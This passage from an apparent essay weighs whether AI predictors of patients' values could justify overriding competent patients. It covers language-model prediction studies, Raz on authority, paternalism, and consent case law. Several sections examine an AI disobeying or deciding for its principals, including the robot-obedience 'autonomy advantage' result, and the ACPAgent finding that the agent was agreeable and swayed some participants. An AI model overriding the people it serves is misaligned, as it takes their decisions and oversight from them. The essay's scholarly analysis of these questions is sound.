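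The tasks in the two studies aren't comparable, so the much higher accuracy here doesn't establish an improvement on the first study. Almost everyone would prefer a kidney that comes sooner and lasts longer, so some of these choices were probably easy to guess without knowing the patient. Giving GPT-4 four more of a patient's choices added only 4.5 points. Without a test that gave it none, it is hard to tell how much GPT-4 learned about individual patients.

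Synthetic patients are also unusually easy to predict. In the kidney study, each one was a set of numbers for how much the patient cared about waiting time and each kind of kidney function, plus some randomness. If the singer were a synthetic patient, her *v* would be exactly 0.5 because a programmer had set it. Synthetic patients don't learn from a hospital stay or change their minds because a daughter is having a baby.

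Language models may not be the best tool for predicting a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving several of them 20 examples of a real person's moral choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82.4 percent of the time when people had to choose, and 76.1 percent when they could also be undecided. The examples contained useful information about the individual that the language models failed to use. A hospital that wanted to predict one kind of choice might do better by asking a patient 20 good questions and fitting a simple model to her answers.

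### ACPAgent

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested a language model on real people making choices about resuscitation. Their system, ACPAgent, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Fifteen adults in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told ACPAgent which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with the family in conflict.

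In each scenario, participants decided whether they would want resuscitation before they saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. They then said whether they agreed with the recommendation, and the agent used their feedback in the next round. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 percent).

That figure counts the recommendations people accepted after reading the agent's reasons. The agent's recommendation matched the choice they had made beforehand in 56 of the 75 cases, or 74.7 percent. In 9 of the 19 mismatches, 12 percent of all cases, the participant then adopted the agent's view. Someone who gave every participant the same answers, resuscitation in the first two scenarios and none in the last three, would have matched 53 of the original choices, so the agent's knowledge of these 15 people added perhaps three matches. That exact pattern can be identified only in hindsight, but it roughly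 follows how bad the prognosis was, so a sensible doctor might well have guessed something close to it.

In those nine cases, participants may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have given in to a fluent explanation. Kenny Choo, who led the team, told Asia Research News, in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric." He said agreement could be high because people go along with the agent, because they trust a machine too readily, or because the model is simply agreeable. One participant complained that the agent never challenged him, and another said it "just followed what I want."

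One man in the workshops said that his mother had wanted a quiet death, but that in the panic of her final hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Studies of accuracy miss this kind of mistake, because he knew what she wanted and would have passed a test of predicting her wishes. His account gives some support to the participants who hoped an agent would hold their relatives and doctors to what they had said.

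Another participant chose resuscitation in four of the five scenarios, although she believed that it rarely works. She wanted her children to know that everyone had tried, so that they wouldn't feel guilty afterward. A model that learned only that she "wants resuscitation" would often predict her choice, but it would be wrong if her children told her that they would rather let her go in peace. Her choice depends on her concern for her children, and counting correct predictions can't show whether a model has learned about that concern or only the choice.

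### The individual or the average person

Research on digital twins tests more directly whether a model has learned about a particular person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on the survey that Toubia and colleagues built for this purpose. The models were given people's earlier answers and predicted their answers on 17 other tasks, with overall accuracy between 67.8 and 72.0 percent.

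A twin can score that well while reflecting little about the person it models. Suppose a survey asks people to rate honesty and gambling from 1 to 10. If every twin answers 9 for honesty and 3 for gambling, each will match the general pattern of most people's answers, but the twins' answers won't distinguish a devoted gambler from someone who has never placed a bet. To test whether twins capture such differences, researchers have to take one question at a time and check whether the people who gave higher ratings also have twins that gave higher ratings.

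Zhang and Ma ran both checks and found that the twins were fairly good at reproducing the pattern of highs and lows within one person's answers. They were poor at telling people apart on a single question, with most correlations below 0.30 (1 is perfect). On about half the tasks, they did no better than random answers. Their guesses also leaned toward the middle, too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

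This is a serious weakness in a tool for medical decisions. A twin whose predictions drift toward the average will usually be right about patients with ordinary preferences, but a standard policy would serve them well anyway. It is least reliable about people like the singer, who need to be consulted because their values are unusual.

The twins were also more rational than the people they represented. In one scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45 percent of people typically refuse it, apparently because of omission bias, the preference for risking harm by doing nothing over causing harm by acting. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma report figures, only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of the twins refused. Removing this bias does not necessarily bring a twin closer to what the person would endorse on reflection, because many people believe, after plenty of reflection, that causing a death is worse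 than allowing one. For those people, a twin without this belief gives a textbook answer instead of one that reflects their morality.

Newer models did not do consistently better. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects in human judgment, more than any other model in the test, but the older DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest accuracy. None of the studies of medical choices used a leading model of late 2026, so their figures may understate what AI can now do. A stronger model might make better use of the 20 examples in the kidney study, but it still couldn't identify a wish that the patient had never expressed or hinted at.

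The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins fill in personality questionnaires, giving them the person's answers to closely related questions worked nearly as well as giving them everything known about the person. Giving them only demographic facts worked much worse. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts did not consistently improve predictions, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait, and often gave near-average scores to people at the extremes.

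When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual personality scores instead of their posts, it could answer the questionnaire fairly consistently with those scores, so its main difficulty was working out what someone is like from their posts. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are old models, and personality is not the same as values, but this is discouraging for a predictor trained mostly on someone's emails and social media, especially since people seldom post about what they would give up to stay alive.

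Twins may also miss changes in a person's preferences. Zhang and Ma used surveys from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic and found that giving the models the date, or information about what was happening at the time, hardly changed how well they predicted people's answers. A patient's preferences can shift after a month in hospital, and a twin built from her earlier answers might still predict her old preferences.

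### Compared with the person's own forecast

None of these studies compared a model's forecast with the person's own. Researchers would need to ask a patient what she expects to choose in six months, have a model predict the same choice, and then see which was right. The medical studies instead compare predictors with relatives, or with what people say they want, a standard each person meets by definition.

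The closest evidence is still Park and colleagues' finding that people matched their own earlier survey answers more often than any model did. For medical choices, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences. Because the review counts patients who changed and the studies of surrogates count correct answers, this figure doesn't show that a patient's own forecast would be right about 70 percent of the time, the same as a relative's or a predictor's. A patient who changes one answer in ten counts as having changed her preferences, even though her old answers match 90 percent of her new ones.

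For patients who can't speak, the case for using a predictor doesn't depend on this comparison. Choo points out that many people have no loving, well-informed relative to decide for them, and that for a growing number the alternative to AI is "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them." A tool that is right 70 percent of the time could be an improvement for them, particularly if it is right about some of the patients whom a standard policy would get wrong. The singer can speak, so a predictor would have to do better than her own judgment, and nobody has shown that one can.

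## Whether better knowledge of someone's values justifies deciding for them

Suppose a predictor does pass that test. The singer's hospital has an AI that knows the medical facts better than she does. Its developers have checked it against patients' considered views and found that it also estimates patients' values better than the patients themselves do. Two premises of the original argument then fail. The singer no longer knows her values better than her adviser does, and the difficulty of conveying them no longer matters, because the AI has inferred them. The remaining premises stand, including the principle that whoever ends up knowing both the facts and the values should decide.

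If we accept that principle, the argument that used to favor the singer now seems to favor the AI; otherwise it favors neither. The argument gave one reason to leave the decision to her, and losing that reason doesn't give us a reason to let the AI decide. If a bookseller turns out to know a customer's taste better than she does, she should probably listen to him more, but that doesn't give him the right to choose what she reads.

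Even if the principle is true, it doesn't clearly justify letting the AI decide. Once the AI has told the singer the survival rates and what it has inferred about her, she also knows both the facts and her values. Putting the AI in charge requires a stronger principle, that authority belongs to whoever knows best even when they could share what they know.

### Knowing better and choosing better

Suppose the singer's true *v*, the value she would give to life without her voice after informed reflection, is 0.60. She believes it is 0.75, and the AI estimates 0.62. Surgery is worth 0.6*v*, which is 0.45 by her figure, so she chooses it over radiotherapy, which is worth 0.40. At her true *v*, surgery is worth only 0.36. She therefore loses 0.04 by choosing it, as much as if she had chosen radiotherapy and its survival rate had dropped from 40 percent to 36. The AI's estimate puts surgery at 0.37,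 so relying on it would lead to the better treatment, radiotherapy.

Now suppose her true *v* is 0.70, and she and the AI give the same figures as before. Surgery is worth 0.42, so her choice is right, and following the AI would leave her 0.02 worse off.

| | True *v* is 0.60 | True *v* is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| She decides (surgery) | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| The AI decides (radiotherapy) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

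Her doctor can't tell these cases apart, because in both she says 0.75 and the AI estimates 0.62, so he has only the AI's record in earlier disagreements to go on. Following the AI gains 0.04 when it is right and loses 0.02 when it is wrong. If every disagreement were like one of these two, a doctor who cared only about results would side with the AI as long as it was right more than a third of the time, even if patients were right more often.

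The closer estimate can also lead to the worse choice. If her true *v* is 0.68, the AI is off by 0.06 and she is off by 0.07, so the AI knows her value slightly better. But surgery is then worth 0.408, which makes it the better choice, and the AI would send her to radiotherapy. The choice depends only on whether the estimate is above or below two thirds. People who say that the best knower should decide probably mean that whoever would choose best should decide.

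### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, refined a theory built on roughly that idea. For Raz, someone with authority over a person can give her a duty to act by telling her to. She is supposed to let the instruction replace her own weighing of the reasons, rather than treat it as one more reason to weigh.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out the conditions under which Raz thinks anyone has such authority. The main one, the "normal justification thesis," is that a person must do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, if she tries to follow the authority's instructions than if she doesn't. The authority must also base its instructions on those same reasons. An AI that steered patients toward whatever their insurers preferred would therefore have no authority over them, even if its advice often happened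 to be right.

The AI in the singer's hospital might meet both conditions. Raz adds an "independence condition," which requires that, on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby explains that this condition is meant to protect autonomy. In Raz's phrase, autonomous people are "part creators of their own moral world." By choosing projects and relationships, they partly settle what is valuable in their own lives, and they can't do that if someone else chooses for them.

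The condition divides the singer's treatment sensibly. She gains nothing by working out her own radiation dose, so on Raz's account an AI that calculates doses well could have authority over that. But whether to risk her life for her voice is about as clear an example as medicine offers of a question where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, because in answering it she partly decides what singing will be to her from now on.

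But Raz treats autonomy as a value that other values can outweigh, so the independence condition protects her less than a right would. He also provides no scale for weighing autonomy. A loss of 0.04 seems worth accepting to make this decision oneself. If she were about to turn down a painless cure because of a passing mood, she would lose far more, and someone who accepted everything Raz says could conclude that the condition no longer protected her.

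Raz also holds that "to exist authorities must be knowable," because people can't reliably follow an authority they can't identify. The singer would need good evidence that the AI chooses better than she does in cases like hers. Kirby finds that Raz's writings are inconsistent about whether she must also believe it. If she must, she can accept authority and still rely on her own judgment, since she uses it to recognize the authority. The AI then gains authority only once she has looked at its record and accepted it, and handing over the choice is her own decision. If she doesn't have to believe it, the AI could have authority over her while she sincerely denied it. Kirby thinks Raz needs this second reading for his view of government, which allows the state to act on truths about the good that some citizens reject.

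Other philosophers reject the normal justification thesis altogether. In *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Himma considers several readings of the thesis and concludes that none is true. Even if Raz is right and the AI meets every condition, it follows only that the singer ought to do what the AI says. Her duty to follow the advice doesn't by itself permit a hospital to force it on her.

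### Deciding, telling or asking

The hospital could use the AI's estimate of her values in at least three ways. It could let the AI decide, which in practice would mean refusing to operate and offering only radiotherapy. She would then get a treatment worth 0.40 whether her true *v* is 0.60 or 0.70, and nobody would find out if the AI had missed something about her.

Or the AI could tell her that it puts her *v* at 0.62, that surgery is the better choice only above 0.67, and that its estimate is based largely on the despairing messages she sent during a month when an injury kept her from singing. She might reread them and realize that she has been talking herself into surgery because her family is frightened, which would fit a true *v* of 0.60. Or she might answer that she was desperate that month because she couldn't pay her rent, and that she has since begun to compose, which she could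 do without a voice. That answer would fit a true *v* of 0.70, and her records contain almost nothing about the composing.

Telling her the AI's view is better than letting the AI decide only if she can sort its good inferences from its bad ones well enough. Suppose the two cases are equally common. Always following the AI gains an average of 0.01 over leaving patients to decide alone. If patients accept its view 80 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong, telling them gains 0.014. If those rates are 60 and 40 percent, telling them gains only 0.008, so by results alone the hospital would do better to let the AI decide.

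The AI could instead withhold its estimate and ask her questions. Villiger distinguishes AI that predicts a person's preferences from AI whose replies prompt the person to think, so that any insight is their own. Asking her for *v* directly would just get 0.75 again. It would help more to ask what she missed during the month without singing, what she would do on an ordinary morning after surgery, or whether she would accept a one-in-three risk of death to keep her voice, the risk at which the two treatments are equally good.

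Questions take time, and she may still get the answer wrong. They can also steer her. An AI that has already estimated her *v* at 0.62 could ask only about what she would lose, and she would believe she had reached the conclusion alone. Her doctor can guard against this by having the AI ask just as carefully about what she would keep. He can also have her answer the questions before she sees the estimate, so that she has her own answer to compare with it.

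Some choices may have no right answer for an AI to know. Philosophers call two options "on a par" when a person can compare them but neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Villiger thinks an AI can still help the person commit to one option and so create a reason for it that didn't exist before. If the singer's treatments are on a par, letting the AI decide would take that commitment away from her without making the choice more accurate.

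### Correcting a person's own value judgments

Paternalism is easiest to defend when someone is wrong about a fact. Ben-Moshe explains in *Internal and External Paternalism* that philosophers call interference "weak paternalism" when it targets the means a person has chosen because they will defeat her own ends. Requiring seat belts is an example, if people really prefer safety to convenience. Strong paternalism interferes because the ends themselves are mistaken. Overriding the singer would be strong paternalism, since she has the survival rates right but is wrong about how much her voice matters. Yet the hospital would be correcting her by her own standards.

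Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism. External paternalism applies a standard from outside the patient, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken. Ben-Moshe illustrates internal paternalism with Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three who breaks his neck in a fall from a horse and will need a ventilator for life. A few days later, with full capacity, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, thinking about such an accident, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse his request because he isn't himself.

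Ben-Moshe asks two questions about a case like this. The first is whether the standard comes from the patient's own judgments, either those of a "true self" made up of his long-held core values or those of an "ideal self" with more imagination and fewer contradictions. Evidence about the true self lies mostly in the past, while evidence about the ideal self concerns what he would come to think. Mr. R. would provide evidence about his ideal self if he asked to die at once while insisting that he most wanted to see his son married next year. The second question is whether he could come to accept the standard by thinking it through, without some kind of conversion. Paternalism is easiest to justify when both answers are yes.

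This is the best case for letting an accurate value model overrule someone, but it supports less than it seems to. Mr. R. was healthy and only imagining paralysis when he made his earlier statement. People often get such forecasts wrong, so it isn't obvious that the statement reflects his true self better than his request does. If he could come to agree with the doctors by thinking it over, they have a reason to give him time. Ben-Moshe accepts that a sincere internal paternalist would avoid anything that stops the patient from deliberating, and that if Mr. R. talks it over for a long time and still wants to die, the doctors should concede that he may really want it.

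A ventilator makes waiting possible because doctors can disconnect it later. The singer's hospital could likewise ask her to wait a week before surgery, if her cancer can safely go untreated that long. Giving her only radiotherapy would be harder to defend on this ground, because treatment would begin before she had a chance to recognize the judgment that supposedly justified it. Ben-Moshe says the risks of internal paternalism may outweigh its benefits, and he doesn't claim that it is justified overall. He would limit it to cases where the doctors, or people close to the patient, know him well, discuss the decision with him at length and watch for their own values influencing it. He also suggests requiring doctors to keep explaining themselves to others who can hold them to account.

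Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, gives a reason to object even when the correction is accurate. On his view, paternalism is wrong because it replaces a person's judgment about which ends to pursue, or how to pursue them, with someone else's supposedly better one. He distinguishes the powers to recognize ends worth choosing, to select among them, and to pursue the ones selected. A hospital that acts on the AI's *v* displaces the singer's selection among her ends. An internal paternalist would reply that the hospital is using her own judgment, the one she would make on reflection. But she hasn't made that judgment yet, so the hospital has only a prediction of it.

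Schwan, however, whom Villiger quotes, suggests that a predictor might help justify overruling a competent patient. Schwan's argument in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* helps to explain this suggestion. He questions the usual view that a patient's autonomy matters if, and only if, she has capacity, and argues that appeals to autonomy conflate two concerns. One is authenticity, or whether a choice fits the person's commitments. A patient can have capacity and still choose against her deepest commitments.

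One argument for this suggestion appeals to consistency. The main reason for using a predictor with unconscious patients is that their relatives guess badly, and if a relative's mistakes justify turning to a more accurate machine, the patient's own mistakes might seem to justify it too. But a relative has the job only in order to deliver what the patient would have chosen, so a better way of delivering it can replace him. Treating the singer the same way assumes that she has the decision only because she is good at finding out her own values, which is the point in dispute.

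The philosopher Julian Savulescu would give a value model a smaller role. Under what he calls "rational non-interventional paternalism," doctors form their own view of what a patient ought to do, all things considered, and try to persuade her by argument, but don't impose it. According to Ben-Moshe, Savulescu thinks this can make patients more autonomous by leaving them better informed about values as well as facts. He also takes seriously the possibility that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If so, even a perfect estimate of the singer's *v* would only be a starting point for the argument, because she could be wrong to value life without her voice at 0.60.

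Madder, in *Existential autonomy*, objects to this model from an anesthetist's standpoint. Madder argues that patients are fully autonomous only if they make their own decisions, so a doctor should say which course is medically best and otherwise help them choose. This seems too strict for a human doctor, since the singer can hear his argument and still say no. The objection is stronger against an AI that can predict which arguments are likely to persuade her. Some people who tested ACPAgent changed their minds to agree with it, and nobody knows how many of those changes were improvements.

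### When obeying costs something, and when it doesn't

A formal result seems to favor acting on the model. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives orders to a robot, the paper's word for any autonomous system. In each round, she orders an action and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The robot's only goal is to get the best result by her preferences, which only she knows. She is "noisily rational", meaning she is more likely to order a better action than a worse one but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders and takes the action that looks best on its current estimate.

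Milli and colleagues compared this robot with one that obeys every order, and called the difference in average reward the "autonomy advantage." The difference is zero whenever the robot obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by disobeying. They proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. This robot averages over all the preferences the person might have, weighted by how probable her orders make them. It obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they call for the best available action. Its advantage is eventually larger with a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders reveal less about them.

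The proof relies on assumptions that don't all fit the singer. The robot learns from a long series of orders, but she will decide about her larynx only once, so the AI has to learn from her other choices. The person in the proof knows her own preferences and errs only in what she orders, whereas the singer is wrong about the value itself. The reward also counts only results. If making this decision herself is worth 0.05 to the singer, she gains 0.04 by letting the AI correct her mistake but loses 0.05, which leaves her worse off. This example illustrates Raz's independence condition, which the theorem doesn't account for unless someone builds it into the reward.

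The result can also reverse when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models either left out some of the features of actions that the person cared about or included irrelevant ones. With irrelevant features included, the robot obeyed more than it would have with a correct model and still ended up with the full advantage. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order.

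Missing features do this damage because they make sensible orders look like mistakes. Imagine an AI whose model of patients includes length of life and pain but not speech. It would treat a singer's request for radiotherapy as a mistake, because she would be accepting a shorter expected life in exchange for nothing the model represents. The problem is milder for the singer who has begun to compose. The model leaves out composing, so the AI puts her *v* at 0.62 when it is really 0.70. In both cases, the AI's estimate comes with no warning that something is missing.

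Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. One simpler type of robot, which adopts whichever preferences make the orders so far most probable, should almost always agree with a person's first order if its model is right. They therefore had the robot obey for the first ten rounds while checking how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to do what the person asked. If this happened too seldom, the robot kept obeying. It did better than a robot without this check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Similarly, if a model of patients' values keeps classing their choices as errors, its developers should first suspect the model.

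Another strength of the simpler robot is that its actions don't change if its designers misjudge how error-prone the person is, while the theoretically best robot's actions can. An AI that assumed the singer was more confused than she is would give too little weight to what she told it. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long run for robots that judge when to follow orders, but for now should make sure that robots err on the side of obedience.

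### Whether advice is enough

Letting patients decide would leave them with their mistakes if helping them choose did little good. The best evidence on whether such help works comes from trials of patient decision aids. These are pamphlets, videos or websites that describe the options and the benefits and harms of each, and help people work out which of these matter most to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence.

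They found that people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those receiving usual care to make an informed choice that fit their values. If 40 of every 100 patients would have made such a choice without an aid, about 70 would with one. Aid users scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge about their options and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They also scored about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale of uncertainty about their own values and were 28 percent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using an aid during a consultation added about a minute and a half.

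Only 21 of the 209 trials contributed to the figure that matters most here, the one on choices that fit people's values. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary for the public, therefore reports only moderate confidence in it. Aids made no difference to regret, though regret is a poor guide to whether a decision was good. The trials compared aids with usual care, not with letting someone else decide, so they can't show that the singer with an aid would choose better than an accurate AI. But they do show that a pamphlet can give patients a good deal of help, and that an AI has to outperform patients who have had help.

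Advice from an AI built around a person's values is newer, and researchers know more about whether people want it than about whether it helps. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people in the United States and Britain about their values. They then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favor and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite option. For example, it told someone who put family first to take a promotion rather than keep more time for the children, because the money would help care for them.

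When people chose which adviser to consult, 40 percent of their choices went to one that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they favored. Another 31 percent went to one that shared their values and recommended their favored option, and 29 percent to one that recommended that option but didn't share their values. People may have wanted someone to challenge them from premises they accepted, which would favor telling the singer the AI's reasons over giving her only its verdict. But the researchers inferred the favored option from the questionnaire, not from what people said they would do. Some participants may have liked the "opposite" recommendation because it was what they wanted all along. In that case, the researchers inferred the wrong decision from an accurate profile of their values, and a hospital that let an AI decide from such a profile would make the same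 mistake.

The participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisers. They refused 12 percent of the time when an adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The consulting and acting tasks were identical, so the difference between 12 and 38 percent comes from how much control people were giving up. People whose values most strongly favored one side refused a draft most often, 41 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for those whose values were more evenly balanced. The tasks were hypothetical and far less serious than cancer, and the study didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Still, many people who would listen to an AI that reasons from their values would not let it act on those values for them.

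Good advice also weakens the case for overruling the people who reject it. Suppose that the AI is right in 60 percent of its disagreements with patients, and that the doctor then explains its reasons to each of them. If 30 percent of the mistaken patients still disagree, along with 90 percent of those who were right, then 54 of every 100 disagreements remain, and the patient is wrong in 18 and right in 36. The AI is therefore right in only a third of the remaining disagreements. If the stakes for each patient were the same as the singer's, where overruling her gains 0.04 if the AI is right and loses 0.02 if it is wrong, a hospital that overruled all the patients who still disagreed would gain nothing on average.

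If the discussion works badly, 80 percent of the mistaken patients don't change their minds. The AI is then still right about 57 percent of the patients who disagree with it, so overruling them would improve the average result. A hospital that doesn't overrule them needs a reason other than the patients' knowledge of their own values.

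## What consent law protects

In England and the United States, a hospital that operated on a competent adult against her will would break the law, however accurately it had estimated her values. The details of this rule are evidence of what judges think it is for, though they don't prove that it is a good rule. If judges let patients decide because patients know their own values best, rather than because patients have a right to decide, what a patient knows should matter much more in their rulings.

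### Rulings that separate facts from values

In 1959 the neurosurgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old with back pain, without telling him that about one percent of such operations lead to paralysis. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk is bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they need. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a new trial.

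Most American courts then asked only whether doctors customarily disclosed the risk. The D.C. Circuit objected that this let the profession decide how much patients may know. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant. "Medical facts are for medical experts," the court wrote, so a patient who sues will usually need an expert to establish the risks of an operation, but not to show that a patient would care about them.

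The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, expecting a large baby and worried about delivering him. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will stick during birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk, because serious harm to the baby was very unlikely and because, if she told patients, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section," which she thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes, and he has cerebral palsy.

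The court held that McLellan should have told her. Working out the risks of a treatment takes medical skill, but the patient is entitled to decide which risks to run, and her reasons may not be medical. A doctor must therefore disclose any risk that a reasonable patient would care about, and any risk that he knows, or should know, this patient would care about. A surgeon might not mention a slight risk of hoarseness to most people, but he would have to mention it to the singer.

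McLellan had predicted that Montgomery would choose a cesarean, and the judges believed her. To win damages, Montgomery had to show that she would have chosen one, and McLellan's own testimony was strong evidence for this. McLellan's correct prediction did not excuse her for withholding the choice. But a defender of the knowledge-based ground would also condemn McLellan, since she used what she knew about her patient's wishes to frustrate them.

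Doctors have more power over which treatments a patient hears about. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a 39-year-old man who went into hospital with chest pain. His cardiologist didn't suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that whether a treatment is a reasonable alternative depends partly on the patient's goals and values.

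The court disagreed. A doctor need not mention a treatment he considers unreasonable for the patient if a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. The judges imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, four of which the doctor properly regards as reasonable. He must explain all four, including those he doesn't recommend, and may leave out the other six.

In *Disappointingly clinical*, legal scholars criticize the ruling as inconsistent with *Montgomery*. The criticism seems weak in the ibuprofen case, where the doctors disagreed about medicine, but stronger in the singer's case. If her surgeon and a responsible body of his colleagues thought a 40 percent chance of survival made radiotherapy unreasonable, he could apparently leave it out of the options he gives her, even though their opinion would depend on how much they value survival.

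On the whole, these rulings match the fact-value division of labor. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* interprets *McCulloch* this way, with the doctor as expert in the medicine and the patient as "the expert in themselves." But the judges did not base the patient's authority on her expertise. The D.C. Circuit derived the doctor's duty to inform from the right of every adult of sound mind to determine what happens to his own body.

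A patient can also exercise the right without the information. In *Montgomery*, the judges said a doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not hear them. She still decides whether to have the treatment. Under the five-premise argument, she would lose her claim to decide because she declined to hear the facts.

### Refusing for bad reasons or none

In the Court of Appeal's *Re T (Adult: Refusal of Medical Treatment)* (1992), Lord Donaldson wrote that an adult with capacity may refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent." This is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients are entitled to decide because they know their own values, because someone who refuses for no reason isn't drawing on values that the doctor has overlooked.

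The courts did not uphold Miss T's own refusal. She was heavily pregnant, ill with pneumonia and taking a narcotic painkiller when she told a nurse that she didn't want a blood transfusion. She had just been alone with her mother, a devout Jehovah's Witness. Staff reassured her that she was unlikely to need blood, and she signed a refusal form that nobody explained to her. When she became critically ill, the courts allowed a transfusion. The trial judge found that she had never meant her refusal to cover a threat to her life, and Donaldson thought the evidence could also have shown that she was unfit to decide or that her mother had overridden her will.

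The next year, in *Re C*, a judge applied Donaldson's principle to a man whose refusal was much like that of Groll's imaginary Mr. Johnson. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, describes C, a 68-year-old with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He developed gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of survival without amputation at 15 percent at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one." He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which worked, and then asked the court to forbid any future amputation without his consent.

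C had delusions. He believed he ran his own international medical practice, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary of *Re C*. His psychiatrist thought he couldn't decide for himself. An outside expert thought he could, although it was unclear whether C doubted that he would die because of his illness or out of ordinary conviction. Mr Justice Thorpe granted the order, finding that C had understood and retained the information about his treatment, believed it in his own way, and made a clear choice. Thorpe didn't ask whether keeping the foot was really worth the risk for C, or whether C would think so on reflection.

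Parliament later put similar principles into the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs England and Wales. According to a Legal Action Group textbook, the Act presumes that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and section 1(4) forbids treating her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. The singer who puts her *v* at 0.75 when it is really 0.60 would easily count as having capacity, since she knows the survival rates, can compare them and can explain what she wants. If an expert witness proved that she had overestimated *v*, that would show only that her decision was unwise.

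Judges have not always been as deferential as these principles suggest. *The Right to Choose* points out that *Re C* was the only case in a line going back to 1989 in which the court had found the patient able to decide. This is partly because hospitals go to court only when they doubt a patient's capacity. But a judge who dreads the result of a refusal can also prevent it by finding that the patient lacked capacity, and Donaldson made that easier by holding that graver decisions require greater capacity. The commentary suggests that *Re T* may have been a borderline case in which the court chose paternalism.

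When judges test a patient's capacity, they check whether she can grasp the facts, but they don't check her judgment of her own values. That judgment is the knowledge that is supposed to give her authority over the doctor, so a defender of the knowledge-based ground can't cite the capacity test as the place where judges check for it.

### When the law gives weight to predicted values

Judges do investigate a patient's values once the patient can no longer decide. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), another man with a severe mental illness refused to have an infected foot amputated. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2015), he would probably die within days without the operation and might live for a few years with it. Mr B had religious delusions and, unlike C, could not weigh the evidence, so the operation would be lawful only if it was in his best interests.

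The judge visited Mr B in hospital. According to University Hospital Southampton's account of the case, Mr B had opposed amputation for a year, and his wishes and religious beliefs were long-standing enough to be integral to him. The judge ruled that surgeons could not lawfully amputate his foot. For a capable adult, the judge wrote, "The decision does not have to be justified to anyone." Both men kept their feet, but C's refusal settled the matter, whereas Mr B's was evidence about what would be good for him.

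Two standards govern decisions for people who lack capacity. Substituted judgment, common in the United States, requires the surrogate to decide what the patient would have chosen. English judges use the best-interests standard, which requires the decision-maker to do what is best for the patient overall, taking into account her past and present wishes, beliefs and values. An accurate predictor of the patient's choice could help with either, though under best interests that choice is one consideration among several.

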